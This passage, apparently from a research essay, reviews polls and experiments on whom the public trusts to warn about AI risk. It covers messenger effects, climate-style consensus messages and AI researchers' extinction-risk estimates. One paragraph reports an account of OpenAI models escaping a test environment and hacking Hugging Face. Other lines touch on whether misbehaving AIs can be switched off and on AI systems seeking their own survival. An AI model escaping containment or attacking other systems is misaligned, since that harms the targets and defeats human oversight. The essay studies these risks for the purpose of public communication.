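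Political differences in trust among Americans are also a poor guide to other countries. Conservatives trust scientists less than liberals do in the United States and several other Western countries. But in 48 countries Cologna and colleagues found no credible evidence that a liberal or conservative outlook made a difference, and in parts of Eastern Europe, South-East Asia and Africa right-leaning people trusted scientists more than left-leaning people did. Comparisons of trust between countries are rough, because people in different places may use the questionnaire's scale differently. The questions were also about scientists in general, so the averages may overstate trust in those who work on AI, as the equivalent American averages do.

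*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) directly connects trust in science to worry about AI, using a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 American adults from October 2025. Democrats and Republicans differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, but saw similar levels of risk in AI. The researchers also sorted respondents by how much authority they give to science, which combines trust in its findings, willingness to let scientists take part in public decisions and confidence that science does good.

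| Authority given to science | AI very or extremely risky for society | AI very or extremely beneficial for society |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 52.9% | 18.0% |
| Moderate | 44.4% | 22.1% |
| High | 48.4% | 36.6% |

People who look up to science were twice as likely as those who do not to expect great benefits from AI, but no more likely to see great risks. If anything, the people who give science the least authority were the most worried. Climate scientists have been trying to alarm people who distrust them, but many people who distrust scientists are already alarmed about AI, and some may be alarmed by the scientists too. A scientist's warning could bring something new to AI's optimists, many of whom are among the people who respect science most.

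### What a trust question leaves out

These polls measured different kinds of trust. Quinnipiac asked about trust in the leaders of AI companies without specifying what they were being trusted to do. Johnson's figure concerns trust in their decisions, while Zhang and Dafoe asked separately about trust to develop AI and trust to manage it. Only the Future of Life Institute asked about guidance, and even that could mean practical advice rather than a prediction of catastrophe.

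People can believe a warning about AI from someone they would not trust to develop it. Trusting people to develop AI means expecting them to use their power well, while believing their warning means thinking they would not have given it unless it were true. A poll respondent may refuse to trust a greedy chief executive with a dangerous technology, yet believe his warning because it seems to go against his interest. That respondent would give Quinnipiac the same answer as someone who dismisses the warning as marketing.

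Support for regulating AI can't be taken as a sign of trust in the regulator. In June and July 2026, 68% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Earlier in the year, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15% preferred the states, and the rest were unsure. People turn to the government because it can pass laws, but that doesn't make a senator a believable authority on whether machines will escape human control. In the 2019 survey, only 27% had even a fair amount of confidence in the federal government to manage AI well, compared with 42% for tech companies.

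Even if pollsters asked people whose warnings they believe, the answers would not show who changes minds. People tend to trust those who agree with them, so someone who was worried about AI long before hearing of Hinton may name him because he shares that worry. People may also misjudge what influences them, as suggested by Hovland and Weiss's experiment, in which distrusted sources had a delayed effect.

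People's opinions of AI scientists also only weakly predict what they want done about AI. Walter and colleagues found that the five factors and ideology together explained 61% of the variation in support for federal funding of climate science, but only 20% for AI science in 2025. Supporting research funding is not the same as heeding a warning, but the comparison suggests that people's policy views depend less on what they think of the scientists for AI than for climate.

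A messenger can only persuade people who do not already agree. Suppose 700 people in an audience of 1,000 trust a professor and 240 trust a chief executive. If 600 of the professor's 700 are already worried about AI, she can persuade at most 100 of the people who trust her. If only 90 of the executive's 240 are worried, he can persuade up to 150. The executive could therefore persuade more people, even though far fewer trust him.

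The numbers are invented, but the pattern may be real. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 16% of adults wanted companies to develop superhuman AI either through normal business processes or as fast as possible. This group said they trusted AI companies for guidance on safety, along with university researchers and technology journalists. The 64% who wanted development halted until it is safe, or never begun, were the most likely to trust no one. So the people who most need persuading of the danger may be unusually willing to listen to Altman or Amodei, whom most of the country distrusts. Only a survey experiment can show whether either man would change their minds.

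## Have experiments shown that the messenger changes views on AI?

No one appears to have published an experiment yet that attributes the same warning about AI to either a company leader or an independent scientist and compares the effect on people's views. Several researchers have come close. Some varied who delivered news about AI's energy use, or who had supposedly written a message about an unrelated policy. Others tested real warnings from real speakers, but the words varied along with the speaker. The best of these experiments suggest that a message's content matters much more than who delivers it, but their messengers were mostly people the audience had little reason to distrust.

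### Scientists and journalists on AI's energy use

The clearest published result concerns AI's effect on the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran an online experiment with a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. They preregistered it, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. Four randomly formed groups read a short text that either praised AI for saving energy or criticised it for consuming too much. The text came from either an academic researcher or a news outlet. A fifth group read nothing.

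Everyone then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from -100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The people who had read nothing averaged 8.5. The table shows how far each text moved opinion from that baseline.

| | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Good news about AI | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Bad news about AI | -28.4 | -30.4 |

The content of the news shifted people's views by 20 or 30 points. Changing the messenger made a difference of 0.3 points for good news and 2.1 points for bad news, and the news outlet had a very slightly larger effect in both cases. Opinions on policy changed less. Bad news raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points on a similar scale, and Brodeur and colleagues found that the messenger had little influence there too.

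The messenger made a statistically significant difference to only one of the survey's 14 outcomes, people's preference between an ordinary fridge and one with AI. Good news from a scientist made the AI fridge about nine points more attractive than the same news from a journalist (p = 0.036). This is probably a fluke. Comparing the two messengers on every outcome, for both good and bad news, would take 28 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, one or two of those would look significant even if the messenger never mattered.

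Messengers may still matter for AI. The journalists in the experiment were reporting scientists' findings, so both versions had scientists' authority behind them, and neither messenger stood to gain from the news. The experiment also did not compare university researchers with company leaders, the pair with the widest gap in polls on stated trust. But Brodeur and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2019 experiment on home heating by Hafner and others, which compared four messengers of differing knowledge and trustworthiness. It also found that the framing mattered and the messenger did not.

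### Experiments with other speakers

Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, studied a subject closer to the public argument about AI. In a preregistered experiment within a representative US survey, they randomly varied both the content of media messages and the source delivering them. The messages covered racial bias in automated decisions, the automation of jobs, and the social effects of large language models. Mitts and Raviv then measured support for regulating AI, using both ordinary opinion questions and tasks that resemble real behaviour. The abstract gives no results, and Mitts (2025) still listed the study as a working paper in July 2025, so it is not yet evidence for or against a messenger effect. Even with results, it would not settle whether the messenger matters for extinction warnings, because none of its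 messages was about extinction.

*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes a Chinese experiment with a better range of messengers. In April 2026, 635 adults saw an invented post from the social network Weibo for 40 seconds. The post described either a visible or an invisible AI risk and came from one of six sources: an AI system, scientists, a government, an AI company, the traditional media or a popular science influencer. People reported their trust in AI and in science before and after reading, as well as how credible they found the post and how much they feared AI. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to comparing a company's warning with a scientist's. Zhang has published the data and the design, but the published description contains no findings. The six sources and two kinds of risk also split the sample into 12 groups of only about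 53 people.

*Expertise and emotion* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment from May 2024 in which 102 students in China each read 24 invented Weibo posts criticising AI. Half the posts came from profiles that independent raters had judged to be expert, and half from profiles judged not to be. Surprisingly, the students rated AI as more useful and easier to use when the critic was an expert than when the critic was not.

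One possible reason is that the researchers drew their expert profiles from a pool that included executives of AI companies and people who regularly recommend AI products. Readers may assume that someone like that is happy with AI overall, even when they complain about it. The result might also support the suspicion that warnings from the industry work as advertising, but this experiment is weak evidence for that. The sample was small, every student saw every kind of post and could have guessed what the researchers were comparing, and people can find AI both useful and dangerous. Liu and colleagues also did not separate executives from academics, which is the distinction that matters most here. Their finding that more emotional posts made students more anxious about AI, whether or not the writer was an expert, is perhaps more relevant to warnings.

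### When the author's label makes little difference

An experiment that was not about AI risk gives some reason to doubt that a famous signatory makes a great difference. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes or letting people import medicines. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages. The researchers told some readers that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing. Everyone rated their support from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

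On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points. Messages labelled as written by AI raised it by 1.04 points less than those labelled as written by a human expert (95% confidence interval: 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more). Messages with the AI label and those with no label differed by 0.11 points. About nine in ten readers who saw a label believed it, so readers had not simply overlooked the labels.

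The paper's title claims slightly more than the data support. The data do not rule out a penalty of 2.89 points, which would be about 30% of a message's whole effect. Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to detect a small difference. When they excluded people who had not believed the label, the penalty for AI grew to 1.82 points (p = 0.063). But this removed 74 people from the human-label group and only 29 from the AI-label group, and because the exclusions depended on what people said after reading, the remaining groups may no longer be alike.

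This experiment may also understate how much a name can matter. Gallegos and colleagues deliberately picked policies on which people had weak opinions. Both labels included the word "expert", and the messages gave evidence that readers could weigh for themselves, which is when theories of persuasion predict that the source will matter least. The label "a policy expert" also names no one, whereas many readers already have an opinion of Sam Altman. Even so, a campaign that spends months recruiting a famous signatory may find that the name moves opinion by a point or so, while the argument may move it by ten.

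For a doctoral dissertation at the University of Missouri, *Persuasion in the Era of Distrust*, Kim (2025) tested articles about climate change in Miami. AI appears in the study only as the supposed author of some articles, so it is not evidence about AI warnings. Kim assigned 1,435 people either to a control group or to one of four articles, which varied in their supposed author (human or AI) and their type of evidence. Articles with testimonial evidence relied on an expert's word for the conclusion, while those with demonstrative evidence explained how the scientists reached it.

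The author label had no direct effect, but the type of evidence did. People were more willing to accept the message when it showed how the scientists reached their conclusions, apparently because they felt less pushed, but they were no more willing to support climate policies. Kim also reports that people found the human-labelled articles more credible, and that articles people found credible were more persuasive. Kim randomised the author label but not credibility, so the link between credibility and persuasion could have other causes. The 2023 extinction statement, with 22 words and hundreds of signatures, relied almost entirely on testimony. If Kim's result carries over to AI, a few paragraphs of explanation might have made people more willing to accept the statement than another hundred signatures would.

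Labels do sometimes matter. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people read a message from the other side of a political argument. Those who believed that it came from an AI rather than a person were more receptive to it and more willing to share it, and in one experiment they felt less hostile towards their opponents. Being receptive to a message is not the same as being persuaded by it, but people who refuse to consider a message won't be persuaded. Gallegos and colleagues chose topics on which few people would refuse to consider the other side's message. The messenger may matter mainly in getting a hostile audience to listen, after which persuasion may depend mostly on the argument.

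### Before-and-after tests of real warnings

The earliest tests of extinction warnings used real speakers. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of such dangers, asked 500 American and Dutch adults the same questions before and after showing them news articles and videos, in surveys of 50 people each. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

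In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with seven new items and 350 Americans. It counted people as more aware if they added AI to their list of likely causes of human extinction or moved it up the list. By this measure an article in The Economist did best, at 52%. A CNN interview with Stuart Russell, a CNBC interview with the psychologist Gary Marcus and an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky in Time reached 48%. Two items from Fox News came last, at around 30%. The group suggested that trusted outlets are more effective, since more than 80% of participants had some trust in the other outlets, while only about 58% had any in Fox.

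That explanation may be right, but the data can't establish it, because the outlet, speaker, argument, length and format all changed from one item to the next. One of the Fox items, an article about Hinton's warning, did badly, but the reason could be Hinton, Fox, a dull article or the particular 50 people who read it. Of the two essays in Time, Yudkowsky's raised the average estimate of the chance of extinction by 11 percentage points, and the other, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy, raised it by about 4. Trust in Time can't explain that gap, but the writers, their arguments or luck could. Readers of the first study also disagreed about why a CNN clip on Stephen Hawking's fears was unusually successful. One credited Hawking's reputation as a genius, and another credited the smooth delivery of a second speaker, James Barrat.

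The groups were so small that chance could plausibly explain the 22-point gap between The Economist and Fox. The margin of error is about 19 points either way, so the true gap could be as small as 3 points or as large as 41. This was also the largest gap among seven items, and the largest of several noisy estimates usually overstates the true difference.

The tests had no control group that read something unrelated to AI. A person who estimates extinction risk, watches a film about it and then estimates it again can easily guess which way the answer is supposed to move. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which compares answers from 89 people, has the same limits. These tests do suggest that a single article or video can shift what people say about extinction, at least for a few minutes, but they cannot separate the speaker's effect from that of the message.

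### Preferring a message and being changed by it

Campaigners have drawn a gloomier lesson from *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a test of 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, carried out for the Seismic Foundation and its partners. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and extinction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly selected messages and chose the most and least compelling. Jobs ranked first, children second and extinction last, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked extinction fourth.

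The message people find most compelling may not be the one that changes their views most. Suppose a message about jobs raises a woman's concern about AI from 7.0 to 7.1 out of 10, because she already worries about her job, while a message about extinction, which she had never thought about, would raise it to 7.8. If someone asks which message is more compelling, she may well pick the one about jobs because she already agrees with it. The opposite could also happen, and the method could not distinguish the two cases because nobody measured opinions before and after. Rankings are also relative, so some theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had been superb, or all useless.

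A randomised trial in Britain gives the low ranking more support. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the Social Change Lab measured how willing 3,467 adults were to act after they had read about various harms from AI. Extinction scored 14 out of 100, lower than any other harm. This is compatible with the Existential Risk Observatory's results, because people can come to believe that extinction is likely and still see nothing useful that they could do about it. But the trial compared harms and not speakers, as did the test for the Seismic Foundation, so neither shows whether a well-chosen messenger would have rescued the extinction message. (When the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* compared statements by Altman, Pope Leo and others, it removed their names first.)

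Only one of these tests cited warnings from company leaders as a reason to worry. In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups of liberals and conservatives who used dials to register their reactions to a script. In July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei were warning of it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the August groups, the firm cut the three names and described how OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard about the incident, and many were horrified. Warnings of catastrophe, which had seemed like fearmongering in July, now seemed plausible.

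An incident may well persuade better than an executive, but this result doesn't prove it, because the firm changed other parts of the script between the rounds. It replaced a claim that AI makes people stupid with a claim that AI dehumanises them, and it added an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. It did not assign people to the two scripts at random, and its summary gives no figures for either effect. No group heard the July argument with a different name, such as Hinton's, in place of the executives'. The conservatives may have distrusted those three men, or they may have found the whole idea far-fetched regardless of who vouched for it.

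### How many people would it take?

Most of these experiments were too small to detect the kind of messenger effect that seems likely. Two quantities determine the size that a researcher needs. One is the smallest difference worth finding, *d*, measured in standard deviations of the answers. The other is *power*, the chance that the experiment will detect a difference of that size if it exists. For the conventional 80% power and 5% significance threshold, the number of people in each group is

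n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where 1.96 comes from the threshold and 0.84 from the power. If d is 0.1, this gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.01, or about 1,570 people per group. A difference of 0.1 standard deviations is small but not trivial. If opinion on a law is split evenly and follows a bell curve, a shift of that size carries about four people in every hundred over to the other side.

The formula can be rearranged to give the smallest difference that an existing experiment had an 80% chance of detecting. The table assumes that the groups in each experiment were equal in size.

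| Experiment | People per messenger | Smallest difference it could reliably find (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Kim | 574 | 0.17 |
| Gallegos and colleagues | 534 | 0.17 |
| Brodeur and colleagues | 428 | 0.19 |
| Zhang | 106 | 0.38 |

Gallegos and colleagues could detect somewhat smaller effects than the table suggests, because they also measured people's views beforehand. But none of the four studies was designed to detect a difference of 0.1. An experiment with 428 people per group would miss a real effect of that size about two times in three. "No significant difference" in these studies therefore means that the messenger probably has no large effect, but it could have a small one.

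Testing whether a messenger works better with one party than the other takes far more people. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether swapping a scientist for a Republican senator helps more among Republicans than among Democrats, by 0.1 standard deviations. She now needs four groups, one for each messenger in each party, and has to subtract one difference from another. All four averages contain random error, so the standard error is √(4/n) standard deviations, compared with √(2/n) for a simple difference, where n is the number of people in each group. Each group must therefore be twice as large as before, with about 3,140 people, and there are four groups instead of two, for a total of about 12,500. If the parties differed by only 0.05, she would need 50,000. A handful of focus groups, like the ones Engagious ran, can suggest that liberals and conservatives react differently to Altman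 but are far too small to establish it.

Samples of this size are expensive but feasible. A University of Zurich team ran three experiments on headlines about AI risk with more than 10,000 Americans and Britons, according to Neuroscience News. Researchers can also save money by asking participants for their opinions before they read anything. If the earlier answers correlate with the later ones at 0.7, adjusting for them removes 49% of the random variation, and the 12,500 participants needed fall to about 6,400.

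### An experiment that would settle the question

Most other recent research has not varied the speaker. The Zurich experiments varied what the headlines said. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026), a registered trial with 1,500 people, compares videos about technology and jobs. The trial *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* varies which part of their own identity people think about before they consider AI, and *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) tested statements of expert agreement. In *Messages, frames and messengers*, a climate communicator reports looking for groups that train trusted messengers on AI and finding none.

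A good experiment would need a statement that several messengers have endorsed, because inventing a quotation for a living person is wrong and readers might realize it is fake. Researchers could use the 2023 extinction statement, which Altman, Amodei, Hinton and Bengio all signed, and truthfully attribute it to any of them. Demis Hassabis also signed it, but he is both a company leader and a Nobel laureate, so using his name would blur the comparison between company leaders and scientists.

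The researcher would first ask about AI in a longer survey on several topics, so that the subject did not stand out. A week later she would assign people at random to one of four groups of about 1,570:

- The first would read something unrelated.
- The second would read the statement with no names.
- The third would read it with the name of a company leader, Altman for half of them and Amodei for the other half.
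- The fourth would read it with the name of Hinton or Bengio.

The second group, which Hovland and Weiss's experiment lacked, would show whether a name helps or harms the statement. Using two names of each kind somewhat reduces the risk of mistaking a fact about Altman for a fact about chief executives in general, though four or five would be better.

Everyone would then estimate the chance that people lose control of AI, say how worried they are, and give an opinion on a specific law. They should also make a choice that costs them something, such as a version of the task in the trial on political polarisation, where participants divide $100 among four organisations. The researcher would then ask who had signed the statement and how expert and honest that person seemed, since asking earlier would draw attention to the name. Her main analysis would include people who had forgotten the name,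 to avoid the problem that Gallegos and colleagues ran into. She would also question everyone again a month later, because the advantage of the more persuasive source faded within weeks in Hovland and Weiss's study and in Berinsky's.

One more group would guard against a misleading null result. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes a "Doomsday" condition, a packet of articles about severe risks from AI, to check whether a single reading session can shift opinion at all. If a similar packet changed people's views and the names did not, the researcher could be fairly sure that the null result came from the names and not the questionnaire.

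A second experiment could compare Republicans and Democrats using the petition against superintelligence, which Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both signed. It would need a larger sample.

With 1,570 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between a company leader and a scientist would be about 0.07 standard deviations either way. If the difference were close to zero, campaigners could choose whichever of them reaches more people. If the statement did worse with Altman's name than with no name, they should leave his name off.

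The experiment would still not measure whether a famous name makes people stop and read, because everyone in a survey has to read the message. That would require a field test, in which a campaign shows the same advertisement under different names and counts how many people click on each version.

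## Can experts warn with authority when they disagree?

When one AI scientist says the technology could kill everyone, a reporter can easily find another who thinks this is nonsense. Climate campaigners dealt with a similar problem by stating how many experts agree, which researchers call a *consensus message*. AI researchers don't agree on how likely extinction is. But most of them think work on AI's dangers deserves a higher priority than it gets, and a consensus message about that would be accurate.

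### The 97% message

The best-known climate figure comes from Cook and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*. They read the abstracts of 11,944 papers on global warming or global climate change. Of these, 66.4% took no position on the cause, 32.6% endorsed the view that people are warming the planet, 0.7% rejected it and 0.3% were uncertain. The 97% is the share of endorsements among the abstracts that took a position:

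32.6 / (32.6 + 0.7 + 0.3) = 97%

Critics have objected that Cook's team left out two-thirds of the papers. But scientists seldom restate what their readers already accept, and when the team asked authors to classify their own papers, the figure was again 97%.

Most people underestimate how far climate scientists agree. Van der Linden and colleagues (2015) proposed that correcting this mistake sets off a chain of other changes, which they called the gateway belief model:

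1. Someone reads that 97% of climate scientists agree and raises their own estimate of the agreement.
2. The higher estimate makes them surer that the climate is changing and that people are the cause, and it makes them more worried.
3. Because they are surer and more worried, they become more willing to support action.

They first tested the model on 1,104 Americans. Većkalov and colleagues (2024) have since run the broadest test, showing consensus messages to 10,527 people in 27 countries. The table gives the effects of the standard 97% message in standard deviations. The last column shows the share of people who saw no message who would score below the average person who saw it, assuming the answers follow a bell curve.

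| What the message changed | Effect | Share scoring lower |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientists' agreement | 0.47 | 68% |
| Beliefs about climate change | 0.06 to 0.10 | 52% to 54% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | No direct effect found | |

The message worked better on people who leaned right or had little trust in climate scientists, probably because they had underestimated the agreement most. A longer version, which added that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis, did no better than the standard one.

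The main objection to consensus messages, as the table shows, is that they teach people that scientists agree but hardly change support for policy. The legal scholar Dan Kahan made this objection to the original American study in 2017, arguing that the message had not measurably changed people's support for action. Van der Linden and colleagues replied that their model predicts an indirect effect, in which the message shifts beliefs and those beliefs then shift support.

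The researchers' reply is plausible, but it depends on a weaker kind of evidence. They randomised who saw the message but not who came to believe it, so the link between beliefs and policy views could have other causes. Still, the 27-country study could easily have missed a small effect on policy support. With about 3,500 people in each of three groups, the smallest difference it could reliably detect was roughly 0.07 standard deviations. Any effect on support would probably be smaller than the effect on beliefs, which was only 0.06 to 0.10. A consensus message costs little and seems to do no harm, but it is unlikely to get a law passed.

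### What agreement tells people about the scientists

*Learning from and about scientists* (Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) argues that people who hear about a consensus also learn something about the scientists. If 97% of a profession agree, its members may be very good at finding the truth, or they may all be biased in the same direction. The researchers asked 2,545 Americans to imagine that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that people are changing the climate. At each level, respondents rated their belief in human-caused climate change, the scientists' skill at detecting the truth, and the scientists' bias, meaning their tendency to take a position whatever the evidence.

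Among the 847 people who received no other information, each extra percentage point of agreement among scientists raised belief by 0.24 points on a 100-point scale. Going from an even split to 99% would add about 12 points. Each point of agreement also led people to rate the scientists in the majority as 0.15 points more skilled and 0.11 points more biased. Republicans and Democrats started far apart but responded in much the same way.

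Orchinik and colleagues estimate that 45% of the effect on belief came from people changing their opinion of the scientists. That share was 40% in a second sample and only 9% in a third, so its size is very uncertain. The scientists' perceived skill was the most important part of that share in all three samples.

About a quarter of respondents believed less in climate change, on average, as agreement rose, and 54% lowered their belief when agreement went from 97% to 99%. Those two extra points should raise belief by only half a point, so many people may have answered a little less carefully the second time. Some may also have found near-unanimity suspicious.

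The researchers also gave some respondents a paragraph on the long history of climate science. Reading it raised belief by a further 2.4 points at any given level of agreement, apparently by making the scientists seem more skilled. A paragraph on how scientific institutions keep bias in check had a less certain effect on belief, and neither paragraph did much to change how biased the scientists seemed.

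If these results carry over to AI, public disagreement among AI researchers should make them look less skilled, but it could also make them look less biased. Since Americans doubt AI scientists' honesty more than their competence, open disagreement might damage the credibility of AI scientists less than that of climatologists. This is a guess, though, and the link between agreement and perceived bias was not clear in all three samples.

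### What AI researchers believe

The most widely quoted surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. About half were asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more.

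A few high estimates can pull the mean far above the median. Suppose ten researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 75%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16.3%. A sceptic could correctly say that the typical researcher puts the risk at 5%. A campaigner could also correctly say that the average estimate is 16%, or that four in ten researchers see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe.

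AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 with 1,580 researchers. Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have higher priority. Alexander thinks the numbers would probably be higher now.

A survey from University College London seems to contradict these results. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed responses collected in the summer of 2024 from 4,260 researchers who had published AI papers. When asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. The survey also found that 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public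 in a separate survey.

The two sets of results are compatible. A researcher who thinks AI has a 10% chance of ending civilisation may still worry most about fraud, which is happening already. No worry in the UCL survey attracted much more than a tenth of researchers, so 3% is less negligible than it sounds, and another 4% chose a separate category for alignment and control problems. The same team, at the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, titled an article *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. But asking researchers about their greatest worry cannot show that they are unconcerned about everything else.

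Experts can take AI risk seriously and still think people overstate it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. They presumably think the danger is real enough to work on but smaller than the most alarming warnings suggest.

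Researchers may also be changing their minds about how fast AI should advance. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found them divided over whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% were in favour, apparently citing the UCL survey. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) described a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This fits with the rapid progress of 2026 and the calls for a slowdown from inside the companies. But the questions and respondents differed between surveys, so the results can't show how many researchers changed their minds.

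### How people can agree on what to do but not on the odds

The 72% who want safety research to be given higher priority don't need to agree on the probability of disaster. Suppose the ten imaginary researchers all think extra safety research is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is at least 2%. Eight of them will support it, including one who says 2% and one who says 75%. If they all think halting AI development is worthwhile only if the chance is above 15%, just three will support a halt. The same group can therefore strongly agree on one policy and split on another.

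Climate scientists' 97% agreement is about warming that has already happened and what caused it. An AI extinction warning is about an event that may never happen, so experts could agree about the risk without expecting extinction. If every AI researcher put the chance of extinction at 5%, they would agree completely, and all of them would think that humanity will probably survive. Most people would still find that alarming, just as passengers would not board an aircraft if its engineers all gave it a 5% chance of crashing.

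Experts can also seem to agree on a more serious warning than they actually do. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The 272 participants judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business continued as usual.

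Here "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage. The result is therefore not necessarily a stronger warning than Grace's figures, although it sounds like one, and quoting it in a warning about extinction would mislead people. The 272 participants' final answers are also not independent judgements, because the method encourages participants to learn from one another.

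### Who counts as an expert?

Any claim about what experts think depends on who counts as an expert. For climate change, that choice affects how strong the consensus is but does not reverse it. In 2009, Peter Doran and Maggie Zimmerman asked 3,146 earth scientists whether human activity was a significant cause of rising temperatures, and 82% said yes. Agreement was higher among those with the most relevant expertise. Of the 77 who specialised in climate and published mainly on it, 75 (97%) said yes.

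In AI, too, the people who study the danger most closely worry about it most. Field asked experts to rate their agreement with various statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows the average answers.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
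| Human-level AI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

(The third statement used the term AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.)

Field describes two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees future AI as an agent with drives of its own. The least concerned experts also knew the least about AI safety theory. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Field suggests that explaining such concepts might narrow the disagreement.

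Learning about AI safety might make experts more worried, but people who already fear AI are also more likely to read about its dangers, and those who find the idea silly have no reason to learn its vocabulary. Similarly, theologians know more than anyone about arguments for the existence of God, but most of them believed in God before they studied theology. This is much less of a problem in climatology, because few people choose the field because they are already convinced of its main conclusion. Field's sample also included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single AI safety fellowship programme. They knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than the other experts did, so each group can say the other lacks relevant knowledge.

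O'Donovan and colleagues question whether anyone should ask AI researchers for such probabilities. They argue that Grace's surveys treat respondents as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that a single number hides how uncertain and varied their views are. They also point out that an organisation focused on existential risk runs the surveys. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies to critics that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is, perhaps partly because the group described an earlier survey too briefly. A check of the 2023 survey found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, which is evidence against the suspicion that only alarmed researchers took part.

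O'Donovan's team is right about forecasting, regardless of how representative the sample is. Researchers surveyed in 2022 gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060, but in the 2023 survey that date moved up to 2047. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that nobody even has a clear framework for thinking about what would happen if AI systems designed ever better successors. Climate scientists can check their models against more than a century of temperature records, while AI researchers estimating the chance of extinction have nothing comparable.

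Professional forecasters have not settled the matter either. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while people with an excellent record of predicting world events gave 0.38%. Both groups also thought it very unlikely that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but one did. A good record of forecasting elections and wars therefore does not guarantee good forecasts about AI.

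AI researchers have authority on some questions relevant to a warning. They know whether anyone can currently read an AI system's aims from its inner workings, and how well the available safeguards perform in tests. A researcher who says "we do not know how to verify that these systems are safe" is speaking from professional knowledge. The same researcher's estimate of a 20% chance of extinction is closer to a personal judgement, and audiences would be right to give it less weight.

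### What an honest consensus message could say

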